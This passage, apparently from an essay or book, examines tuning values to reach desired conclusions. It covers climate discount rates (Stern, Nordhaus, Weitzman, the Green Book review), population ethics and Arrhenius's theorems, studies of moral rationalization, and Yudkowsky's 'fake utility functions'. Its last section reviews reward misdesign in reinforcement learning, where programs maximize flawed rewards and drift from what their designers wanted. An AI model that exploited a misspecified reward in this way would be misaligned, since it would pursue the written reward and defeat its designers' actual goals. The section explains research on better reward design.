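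The cost and damage figures are also open to dispute. Weitzman reports that damage estimates usually range from 0% to 3% of GDP, and suspects that the cuts would cost at least twice as much as Stern estimated. If the cuts cost 2% of GDP, every number in the last column halves, and raising either δ or η alone is enough to justify rejecting the spending.

### The charge of reverse engineering

Nordhaus argued in 2007 that Stern's conclusions would not hold under assumptions that matched market interest rates and savings. When he put Stern's values of δ and η into his own model, the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to about 3, so that the model's interest rates matched market returns again. The carbon price returned to near its original level.

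Stern's main ethical argument was that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. This supports a low δ, but Nordhaus's second run shows that a low δ doesn't lead to urgent action without a low η as well. Stern therefore needed a separate reason for setting η at 1.

Weitzman suggests that most economists would accept 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for g, which gives a discount rate of 6%. Damage a century from now then counts for a hundredth of what it does at Stern's rate. An "uncharitable critic", in Weitzman's words, might suspect Stern of choosing low values to "reverse-engineer" the case for immediate action. But Weitzman also offers a kinder explanation, that Stern was worried about a small chance of catastrophe and could express this in a conventional model only through the discount rate.

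To test Stern's values outside climate policy, Weitzman asks how much a family would save if it shared them. If the family saves a constant share s of its income and earns interest at r, its consumption grows at s × r. Putting this growth rate into the Ramsey rule gives:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With an interest rate of 6% and Stern's values of δ and η, the family saves 98% of its income. With Weitzman's values, it saves a third. It also saves a third if δ is 0 and η is 3, so the absurdly high saving rate under Stern's values is not an objection to a low δ alone.

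Stern can reply that a family's savings don't show what one generation owes another, since unborn people can't take part in today's markets. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, accuses critics of misapplying standard discounting, partly by overlooking problems with market information and paying too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters because the Ramsey rule discounts the future partly on the assumption that people will be richer. If climate change made consumption fall by 1% a year, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2 would give a discount rate of −1.9%. A high η would then strengthen the case for cutting emissions.

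### Whether later welfare counts for less

Stern set δ at 0.1% a year rather than zero because humanity might not survive. That rate corresponds to a chance of nearly 10% that nobody will be alive in a century. Someone with no view about climate policy could understand this reason for discounting and argue about the probability.

At the higher δ of 1.5%, a unit of welfare in 500 years counts for about 1/1,700 of a unit today. Applied to deaths, this makes one death now as bad as about 1,700 similar deaths then. Nordhaus can answer that he chose the figure to describe how people save and invest, not how much future lives matter. But then he needs a further argument for using it to decide how much protection future people should get.

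Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defend discounting on ethical grounds. They argue that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, which allows us to give more weight to people close to us. The view goes back to David Hume, and they think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. This case for discounting has the same structure as Abe's reason for ranking his own broken promise lower than Bert's.

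Agent-relative ethics independently supports some discounting, but not obviously a constant yearly rate. We may care more about our children than about our great-grandchildren, yet feel equally distant from people born 400 and 500 years from now. A rate of 1.5% a year gives the second group less than a quarter of the weight of the first. Partiality also applies to people alive today, so anyone who uses it to discount the future has to consider whether it would also justify ignoring foreigners.

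### The same elasticity in other decisions

The elasticity affects how much a government should redistribute now as well as how much it should spend on the future. Suppose one person consumes ten times as much as another. If η is 1, taking a dollar from the richer person is worthwhile as long as at least 10 cents reaches the poorer one. If η is 2, a single cent is enough. A high elasticity therefore favours poor people over rich people today, and people today over their richer descendants.

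Weitzman thinks Stern treated the elasticity inconsistently. When the *Review* describes the harm that climate change will do to poor countries, it implicitly relies on a high elasticity, but its discount rate uses the lowest value that most economists would consider. There may be reasons to treat inequality between generations differently from inequality within one, but without such a reason, an analyst who uses two values can choose whichever suits each argument.

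Until recently the British government used two values for the elasticity. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the standard discount rate at 3.5%. According to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), this rate assumed a value of 1, while the Treasury's guidance on giving more weight to benefits for poorer people assumed 1.3. The review, which the Treasury commissioned, recommended 1.25 for both.

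They also recommended changing most of the other parameters:

| Component | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Catastrophic risk | 1% | none |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding after comparison with other evidence | none | 0.125% |
| Risk of the project | none | 1% |
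| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

Freeman and Groom calculated a figure of 1.875% and then adjusted it to 2%, so the adjustment is post hoc. But they explain that the Ramsey rule is only a simplified model. The adjustment also has independent support, because the government bond yields, international guidelines and survey they cite all point to about 2%.

In November 2026 the government cut its standard rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). A benefit of £1 in 30 years is now worth 41p instead of 36p. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

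### Fixing one rate

Experts disagree less than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median answer for pure time preference was 0.5%, the most common answer was zero, and the median long-run discount rate was 2%. The ranges that 92% of them found acceptable included some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% lies in this interval and Nordhaus's 5.5% is far above it. But a survey of economists is better evidence about growth than about pure time preference, which is partly an ethical question.

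Weitzman shows why people who are unsure about the discount rate should lean towards the low end. Suppose 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be right. With continuous compounding, a dollar in a century is worth about 25 cents today at 1.4% and a quarter of a cent at 6%, so its average value is about 12 cents. That corresponds to a rate of about 2%, well below the 3.7% average of the two rates. Even a person who gives Stern's 1.4% only a 10% chance of being right should value the dollar at about 2.7 cents, roughly 11 times its value at 6%.

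This reasoning works best for uncertainty about facts such as future growth. Averaging over moral views in the same way is more controversial, and someone still has to choose the probabilities. A designer who wants a low rate could nearly get it by assigning a modest probability to Stern's position.

Freeman and Groom's own figures leave considerable room for disagreement. They consider values of 0% or 0.5% plausible for pure time preference, 1 to 1.5 for the elasticity, 1% to 1.75% for growth, and −1% to 0% for the disaster adjustment. Before adding project risk, the lowest values give a rate of 0% and the highest give about 3.1%. With 1% added for risk, £1 in 30 years is worth 74p today at the lower rate and 30p at the higher rate.

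They nevertheless recommend that officials stop doing sensitivity analysis on the discount rate. In their view, a present value should express the Treasury's single best judgement about social welfare. A fixed rate also prevents a department from searching for one that makes its favourite project look worthwhile. But readers then can't see whether the verdict depends on a contested number. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom would therefore publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that critics could apply their own rate.

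People can still redescribe a project after the rate is fixed. The review proposes a lower rate for social insurance, meaning projects that help most when society is in severe trouble, such as pandemic preparation. Both rates would fall over long periods. On the proposed schedules, £1 in a century is worth about 8p today for a standard project and 34p for social insurance. A department could more than quadruple the value of a benefit a century away by having its project reclassified as social insurance. Freeman and Groom would allow this only in exceptional cases, after the department had persuaded the Treasury.

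Weitzman suggests treating climate policy similarly. We could include the chance of a catastrophe in the model and ask how much insurance to buy, instead of lowering the discount rate for everything. People could then argue directly about the probability and severity of the catastrophe. A very low discount rate hides those questions and also raises the value of future benefits unrelated to catastrophes.

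### The repugnant conclusion

The Ramsey rule is a way to compare benefits to people at different times, but not to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist, which is a question for population ethics. Total utilitarianism ranks such futures by adding up everyone's welfare. Let 0 be the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Then 1,000 lives at 100 have a total of 100,000, and 100,001 lives at 1 have a total of 100,001, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population as better.

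Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named this the "repugnant conclusion" in 1984, and many philosophers wanted a theory that avoids it.

One remedy is critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed and defended. We choose a critical level c and subtract it from each person's welfare before adding:

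V = Σ (welfare − c)

With a critical level of 5, the 1,000 happy people contribute 95 each, or 95,000 in total. A life at welfare level 1 contributes −4, so no number of such lives can produce a higher total.

But suppose we have to add either 10 lives at −20 or 100 lives at 1 to an existing population. The 10 people suffer so much that their lives are bad for them, while the 100 have lives worth living. With a critical level of 5, the first option changes the total by 10 × (−25) = −250 and the second by 100 × (−4) = −400. Under the theory, we should therefore add the 10 people who suffer. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the "sadistic conclusion".

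Changing the critical level doesn't solve the problem:

| Critical level | Adding 10 lives at −20 | Adding 100 lives at 1 | Better addition | Enough lives beat 1,000 lives at 100 if their welfare is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | +100 | Lives at 1 | above 0 |
| 2 | −220 | −100 | Lives at 1 | above 2 |
| 5 | −250 | −400 | Lives at −20 | above 5 |
| 10 | −300 | −900 | Lives at −20 | above 10 |

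Any critical level above 0 leads to the sadistic conclusion for some numbers of people. A designer who picks a level of 3 avoids it for these two additions, where it appears only above 3⅓, but not when the choice is between adding 10 lives at −20 and adding 116 lives at 1, which change the total by −230 and −232. Lowering the level means more people must be added before the problem appears, but it also lets worse lives outweigh the 1,000 happy ones.

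Using average welfare instead of a total also favours adding the 10 people who suffer over adding the 100 whose lives are worth living. If 1,000 people live at 100, adding the 10 lowers the average to 98.8, while adding the 100 lowers it to 91.

### Where to put zero

The zero point of the welfare scale can affect how outcomes rank only when population size varies, because in a fixed population, adding the same amount to everyone's welfare changes every total equally. Suppose we decide that lives we used to place at 5 are neither good nor bad, and relabel them 0. Total utilitarianism on the new scale then ranks outcomes exactly as critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 5 does on the old scale.

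The sadistic conclusion also seems to disappear, because a life that used to score 1 now scores −4 and counts as bad. But we have only moved the disagreement to which lives are worth living. That is an improvement if we can settle the new disagreement without thinking about population sizes, for example by asking whether people with such lives are glad to be alive, but it is tuning if we declare those lives bad only to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

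Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, one population is better than another only if it has the higher total at every level in the range. Neither 1,000 lives at 100 nor a huge number at 1 is better than the other, because the larger population has the higher total at a level of 0 and the lower total at 10. This avoids the repugnant conclusion. The view also doesn't imply that we should add 10 lives at −20 instead of 100 at 1, but it doesn't imply that adding the 100 is better either. Because it leaves some populations unranked, no single utility function can represent it.

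### Arrhenius's theorems

The failure of a few formulas doesn't show that every formula fails. A simplified version of an argument from Parfit suggests why the problem is so persistent. Compare three populations:

1. The first has 1,000 people at 100.
2. The second has the same 1,000 people at 101, and another 200,000 people at 1.
3. The third has the same 201,000 people as the second, all at 1.5.

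The second population seems better than the first, because everyone in the first is better off in the second and the added lives are all worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, the third is better than the first, which is the repugnant conclusion.

A critical-level utilitarian can reject the first step of Parfit's argument because, with a critical level of 5, the 200,000 extra lives count as a large loss. This reply also commits them to the sadistic conclusion, which does not appear in Parfit's argument.

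Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that leave fewer ways out. A theorem he published in 2000 concerns theories that rank populations by their members' welfare, and it uses three conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
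- Minimal priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

Any theory that meets these conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size, despite having lower average welfare.

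A designer can't meet all three conditions and avoid all three conclusions by changing the critical level or finding a cleverer formula. We need the theorem to know this, because sensitivity analysis tests only the values and formulas that someone thinks of trying. Sensitivity analysis can still show how the trade-off changes as the critical level rises.

The theorem covers only rankings based on welfare, so we could try to avoid it by describing populations in more detail and adding a separate value for equality, freedom or beauty. This helps only if the new value changes the verdict in the troublesome cases, and we can usually describe versions of those cases where the populations are equally free or their surroundings equally beautiful.

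### Which verdict to give up

Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists published a joint statement in 2021, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They did not all accept the conclusion itself, and a signatory could still regard it as a serious objection to a theory, though not an automatically decisive one.

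The statement came after decades in which philosophers had failed to find a theory that delivered every verdict they wanted. Arrhenius's theorems show that at least one of the conditions or verdicts has to go, and any of them may be the mistake. That gives the signatories a better reason for relaxing the requirement than the one a critic might suspect, which is that no theory could meet it. But the theorems are no more reason to give up this verdict than any of the others.

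Defenders of the repugnant conclusion therefore need to explain why our intuition about it is less reliable than our intuitions about the alternatives. They can point out that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that we may picture a life at 1 as miserable even though the example stipulates that it is worth living. The first explanation applies less to the sadistic conclusion because we can produce it with only 110 people. But many people remain confident that the huge population is worse after hearing both explanations. To keep that verdict, they have to accept another of the unwelcome conclusions or reject one of Arrhenius's conditions.

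## Choosing principles to suit a conclusion

Philosophers who reject one of Arrhenius's conditions to avoid the repugnant conclusion know which conclusion they are trying to avoid. Other people may choose principles or weights to suit a conclusion without noticing, which makes their tuning harder to correct.

An experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner in 2002 suggests that people choose weights to suit a conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how participants assessed college applicants, some with high admissions test scores and mediocre school records, and others with the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower than white ones. They also tended to give more weight to whichever credential was weaker for the Black applicant. Participants who scored low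 on prejudice didn't show this pattern. Either choice of weights would be easy to defend to someone who saw only one applicant.

### Reasons found afterwards

Schwitzgebel and Ellis would call this rationalization. They say a person rationalizes when they favour a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest, and this then biases their search for a justification. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana keeps it, telling herself that people who can't count change shouldn't sell newspapers, and that some of the papers she bought last week were wet. She would have thought it plainly wrong if someone else had kept the money.

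Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for detecting rationalization. Would Dana have been just as confident if these justifications hadn't been available? Would she have found them good enough if she hadn't wanted the money? If the answer is yes to the first and no to the second, she is probably rationalizing. But the questions don't define rationalization, because someone can rationalize without giving those answers. They may still give up if they can't find a remotely plausible justification, and a biased search sometimes turns up an argument that would convince an impartial person.

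Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion isn't a fault in itself. If ice cream manufacturers published a study reporting that ice cream adds three years to your life, you would be right to expect a flaw and look for it.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that we reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and that most moral reasoning comes afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, using two forms of birth control. They enjoy it, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most participants say it was wrong. Some mention birth defects, and when the interviewer reminds them of the birth control, they suggest that having sex will damage the siblings' relationship. When that reason fails too, they say they can't explain why it is wrong but they know it is.

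Critics dispute this interpretation. Participants may reasonably doubt that the two could have known in advance that no harm would follow, in which case the participants' stated reasons were real. Being unable to explain a verdict also doesn't show that someone reached it for a bad reason. To show that a preference affects which principles people adopt, we need experiments that change the preference while keeping the relevant facts the same.

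### Changing the victim's name

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, ran five experiments of roughly this kind. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when we decide whether to harm someone for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race was irrelevant, and 87% said nationality was irrelevant.

In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half the students read that the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read that the man was named Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white.

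The students rated whether the act was justified and whether it was moral. They also rated three general statements, including one that we should never violate core principles, such as not killing innocent people, even for a better result. The researchers combined the five answers into a single score for consequentialism. Politically liberal students scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference.

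This result is harder to interpret because the scenarios varied the orchestra being saved as well as the person who dies. The second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the name of a badly injured man who might be thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. Liberals again scored higher when the man was Chip. Yet when asked whether a different race would have changed their answers, 92% of the members of the public said no.

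Perhaps some liberals sincerely believe that a Black man's life should count for more because of past injustice. To test this, the researchers gave 38 students both versions of the trolley case, one after the other. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject the sacrifice in both cases, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept it in both. Twenty-four students gave the same score each time, and all 38 wrote that race shouldn't matter. They seem to have believed in the principle they chose, even though the name they saw first had influenced the choice.

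Conservatives showed a similar bias in an experiment in which 144 students read about an Iraq War attack that foreseeably killed civilians. Conservatives were more accepting of the attack when American troops killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones, and liberals showed no reliable difference. This comparison isolates bias less well than the lifeboat one, because someone who thought the American cause was just had a reason to judge the two attacks differently.

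In the last experiment, the researchers tried to create the preference themselves. They asked 92 students to unscramble sentences that contained either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words about multiculturalism, such as "diversity" and "equal". When the victims were Iraqi, the group given patriotic words averaged 4.17 out of 7 for consequentialism, and the other group averaged 3.59. When the victims were American, the two groups did not differ reliably.

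These results are all in the same direction, but none is very strong. In four of the five experiments, the main result had a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong in 3% to 5% of experiments. The analysis of the 38 students appears to treat their 76 answers as independent, although each student's two answers were almost identical, so the evidence is weaker than its p-value suggests.

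The score also mixes verdicts with principles. A liberal student's score would fall if they thought it especially wrong to kill Tyrone, even if they hadn't changed their mind about any general statement. To find out whether principles change too, we need to look at them separately.

### Changing the order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) studied this in professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. They used the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a merely foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why many people allow the bystander to divert the trolley but not to push the man off the footbridge.

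People who read the footbridge case first tend to condemn both pushing the man and diverting the trolley. People who read about diverting the trolley first tend to approve of it but still condemn pushing the man. Philosophers showed this order effect as much as anyone else. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using a death as a means is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect.

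Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who first read about diverting the trolley endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who first read the footbridge case. The difference was larger when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed responses in the same direction. One such pair compares a drunk driver who kills someone with an equally drunk driver who doesn't.

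In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the 2015 study that found order effects on judgments about cases even after reflection, the effect on the doctrine did not reappear:

| Philosophers endorsing the doctrine | Order favouring different verdicts | Order favouring the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, trolley cases | 62% | 46% |
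| 2012, trolley and moral luck cases | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, trolley and moral luck cases, ethics specialists with PhDs | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, trolley cases | 59% | 62% |

The later study, of 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, confirmed that order affects verdicts. When diverting the trolley came first, 24% of participants rated it the same as pushing the man, and when it came second, 45% did. The study differed from the original by leaving out the moral luck cases, adding other cases, and telling half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who hadn't heard of such research answered a version close to the original, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

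Philosophers' answers about another principle did change in 2015. Some participants had read a version in which someone drops the man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever instead of pushing him. Of the philosophers who read about the lever, 32% later said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. So there is good evidence that irrelevant factors affect philosophers' verdicts, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that later studies have confirmed this. The evidence that philosophers then choose principles to match their verdicts is mixed.

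The order in which a whole field considers cases might also affect its judgments. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discusses cases in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the diverted trolley will still kill them unless the one person's body stops it. Philosophers first considered such a case alongside the ordinary side track, and many judged that the bystander may divert the trolley. When Otsuka showed students a looping case straight after the footbridge case, most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one person was wrong. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

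### Whether rationalization can be useful

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalization can be useful. Suppose an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about falling. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that played no part in what it did, but the belief is true and will be useful elsewhere. Cushman's argument is that instincts, habits and social norms contain a lot of information about how to act, and we can make some of it available to reasoning by pretending that we acted for reasons. Cushman expects this to help on average, though not in every case.

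This could justify taking our reaction to the footbridge case seriously. People who are strongly reluctant to push others in front of vehicles may have learned something worth knowing, and a principle against using people as a means might be a reasonable attempt to express it. But in Cushman's account, instincts are useful because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A tendency to favour our own group may have helped them too, so this kind of usefulness doesn't show that a moral principle is right. It is also hard to see what anyone could learn from the order in which two questions are asked. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), a reply to Cushman, denies that inventing reasons for a past action is the typical form of rationalization, and argues that his account obscures some of its harms.

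A different reply is that a principle can be true even if someone adopted it for a bad reason. A commenter asked Schwitzgebel how the philosophers' behaviour differed from the normal practice of looking for principles behind our moral judgments. Schwitzgebel answered that people can arrive at a true principle by rationalizing, and even defend it soundly. But he was troubled that the philosophers' support for the principle depended on factors they would reject if they knew about them.

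The bias therefore affects how much we can infer from someone's endorsement of a principle. If 70% of philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect after reading cases in one order and 28% after another, a vote among them is poor evidence for or against it, though this doesn't change how good the arguments for the doctrine are. We also have to be careful about accusing people of this bias because, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out, assuming that our opponents are rationalizing can be a convenient way to dismiss them.

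### Fake utility functions

Many people accept the principles discussed so far. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes people who think they have discovered a single value from which all others follow. Yudkowsky works on making advanced AI safe and often meets people who believe an AI far more intelligent than us would behave well if it maximized one simple thing.

Suppose someone proposes giving an AI a utility function that values complexity. We object that the AI might not care whether mothers love their children. They reply that the parent-child relationship is very complex, so the AI would encourage it.

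Yudkowsky points out that an AI that really maximized complexity would keep looking for something even more complex. Suppose a loving family scores 60 for complexity, while a family feud with three generations of lawsuits scores 90. The AI would then prefer the feud. If the person who proposed maximizing complexity objects, complexity can't be the only thing they value.

Yudkowsky's test is to check which value is used to justify the other. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love is good because it is complex, and that we should stop valuing it if it became simpler. Someone who recommends complexity because it will lead to love is treating love as what matters. Their utility function is fake, in Yudkowsky's sense, because their verdicts don't come from it.

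We can apply the same test to the foundation's director, who put project C first by adding a bonus of 1 for local control. Suppose instead that local people would run project A and outsiders would run C. With equal weights, A would score 3 and C would score 1.35. A director who cares about local control should then be happy to fund A. If the director still wants to fund C, local control was not the real reason for choosing it.

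The direction of an argument isn't always so revealing. A physicist can cite the tides as evidence for a theory of gravity, even though gravity explains the tides. Similarly, a utilitarian can cite the value of parental love as evidence that happiness is what matters, then explain the value of love by the happiness it brings. Anyone who revises principles and judgments together argues in both directions. It is therefore more informative to ask whether a person would choose love or complexity if they couldn't have both.

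A person who chooses love may still value complexity, just not enough to give up love for it. Or they may use complexity as a rough guide, as a government might use national income to gauge welfare. It makes sense to recommend a guide for its results, as long as we stop following it when the results are bad. But in either case, complexity can't be the person's whole utility function, as they originally claimed it was.

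The experiments suggest that we shouldn't rely too much on people's own answers to such questions. Most members of the public in the lifeboat experiment denied that race would have made a difference to them, and the students who read about both Tyrone and Chip made their second answer match their first. If we ask the director about the original projects and then immediately about the swapped ones, we may learn only that the director wants to look consistent. We could instead show only the swapped version to other people with similar preferences, or look at what the director did in earlier cases.

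### Whether human values are too complex for a simple function

Yudkowsky also claims that no simple utility function could reproduce human values. Evolution left us with many different desires, and a parent's love for a child doesn't derive from romantic love or any more basic value. Yudkowsky thinks reducing all these values to a simple function is as impossible as compressing a large file to 10 bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities. If we left out even one important value, such as control over our own lives, an AI that gave us everything else might still make the world terrible.

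Yudkowsky's *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), a companion post, mentions happiness as one of the simple functions people propose most often. The philosopher Toby Ord defended happiness in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*. He argued that utilitarians don't have to believe happiness is all we aim at, because their theory is about what is good for us. He gave the example of someone with a brain malfunction who sincerely tries to lose their friends, knowledge and pleasure, which makes their life worse even though they want it. Likewise, people may want many things even if happiness is the only thing that makes their lives go better.

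Yudkowsky asked why people should accept this if happiness isn't what they want, consciously or unconsciously, and they still reject it after treating the question as a serious moral one. Ord replied that this was a clash of intuitions, not an argument against the theory. To refute the theory, we would have to show that it conflicts with something many people still find obvious after careful reflection.

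Their disagreement is partly about what the function is for. The variety of people's desires is strong evidence that a function describing what they want will be complicated. To conclude the same about a function that measures what is good for them, we also need a reason to think that their desires are a reliable guide to it. Yudkowsky sees less of a gap between what people want and what is good for them. He holds that morality has real answers for us, but that a mind built differently could have a different morality. Someone who thinks that moral truths are the same for every mind can accept everything he says about evolution and still hope for a simple theory.

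Other commenters raised related objections. One compared moral theories to physical laws, which scientists keep simple even though their measurements scatter around them. The comparison holds only if our moral verdicts are noisy measurements of something. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that people have a coherent utility function at all, and suggested using simplicity to choose among the moral theories we could bring ourselves to accept. A third had tried to summarize their own morality in as few values as possible, and often decided that the morality needed to change when it disagreed with the summary.

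The direction test doesn't depend on whether there is one basic value or many. Ord could believe that happiness is the only good and still use the test against someone who proposes that value is more complex. And someone who accepts twenty basic values can still invent a twenty-first to defend a verdict they want.

### What the direction test misses

The test can't show that a sincere person is wrong. Yudkowsky imagines someone whose single great value is bananas and who eventually says that sex is good only when it leads to bananas. This person passes the test because they really would give up everything else for bananas. Yudkowsky takes consolation in the fact that they won't convince anyone else. A commenter called this perhaps the poorest argument on the site, since other people might reject a correct utility function because of their own biases.

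Total utilitarians who accept the repugnant conclusion also pass, because they keep to their theory when its implications are unwelcome as well as when they are attractive. This shows that they are sincere. To decide whether they are right, we still have to weigh their reasons against our confidence that the smaller, happier population is better.

The test can also miss a function that has too many clauses. Simple functions are easy to catch because they soon recommend something their supporters dislike. But if a designer adds a clause for every verdict they want, they never have to accept one they dislike in the cases they have considered. We can sometimes test the clauses one at a time, as we did by giving local control to project A. If the director had simply written "add 1 to project C", though, there would be no feature to give to another project.

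## Tuning the values of AI systems

Engineers write utility functions for machines to maximize, and often adjust them until the machine does what they want. In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward function gives a program a number after each step, and the program learns by trial and error to increase the total. The foundation's director could work out on paper which project a function favoured, but an engineer usually has to train a program to find out what behaviour a reward function produces.

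### Trial and error

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual method, which they call trial-and-error reward design:

1. Write a reward function, typically a weighted sum such as points for progress minus a penalty for collisions.
2. Train a program with it.
3. Watch how the program behaves.
4. Change the weights or the terms, and repeat until the behaviour is good enough.

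They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams told them how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had worked this way.

Knox and colleagues then checked nine of the reward functions against the nearly universal preference that a car stay parked rather than drive halfway to its destination and crash. Seven ranked the crash higher. This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 5 − 4 = 1, while staying parked scores 0.

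Raising the penalty to 10 corrects the ranking, since a crash now scores −5, but the car still takes far too many risks. A completed trip scores 10, so driving is as good as staying parked when the chance p of arriving safely satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, or p = 1/3. The car should therefore set off even if it will crash on almost two trips in three. Keeping it parked unless fewer than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash would require a penalty of about a million.

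This reverses the von Neumann–Morgenstern procedure, since we start with the numbers and work out the attitude to gambles. By this test, none of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. An engineer who tunes the weights until the car drives well in tests may never notice this, because the tests provide little information about outcomes that the trained car rarely reaches.

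### Rewards that suit one learner

An engineer using trial and error may also end up with weights that suit one learning algorithm and work badly with others, because a program's behavior depends on its learning algorithm as well as its reward function. Knox and colleagues suspected this, and Booth, Knox and colleagues tested it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

They used a simple game called Hungry Thirsty, in which a program moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would match the goal exactly, but designers often add a reward for drinking so that the program learns faster.

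Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and discarded the functions that plainly made it best to drink forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten programs with each function and ranked the functions by how long the programs went without hunger. Then they changed the learner and ranked the functions again. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

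| What they changed | Reward functions | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| How much the learner discounts later rewards | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| How quickly it updates its estimates | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| The algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The algorithm, for five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With only ten programs per function, chance would lower these correlations somewhat. But when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with many more programs, the differences remained. One reward function gave an average of about 232,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another, out of a possible million.

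They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, a program could maximize the submitted function in at least one layout of the grid without doing what the designer wanted. Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed in itself. One participant gave a score of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both.

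The best policy under those numbers is to drink forever and never eat, though they look sensible until we add them up over time. Suppose food is nine steps from water and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. A program that walks to the food gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, 1 for a single meal, and about −9 while it walks back hungry and thirsty. The round trip totals about −5.3, whereas staying at the water for the same 19 steps gets 5.7.

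Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward functions, meaning that each had tried another function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting. The participants were competing for a bonus that depended on how well their function worked with their own algorithm, so it was reasonable to choose a function that suited that algorithm. This becomes a problem when someone else treats the function as a statement of the goal, or uses it to decide which of two algorithms is better. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the goal and another to help the program learn.

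### Treating a written reward as evidence

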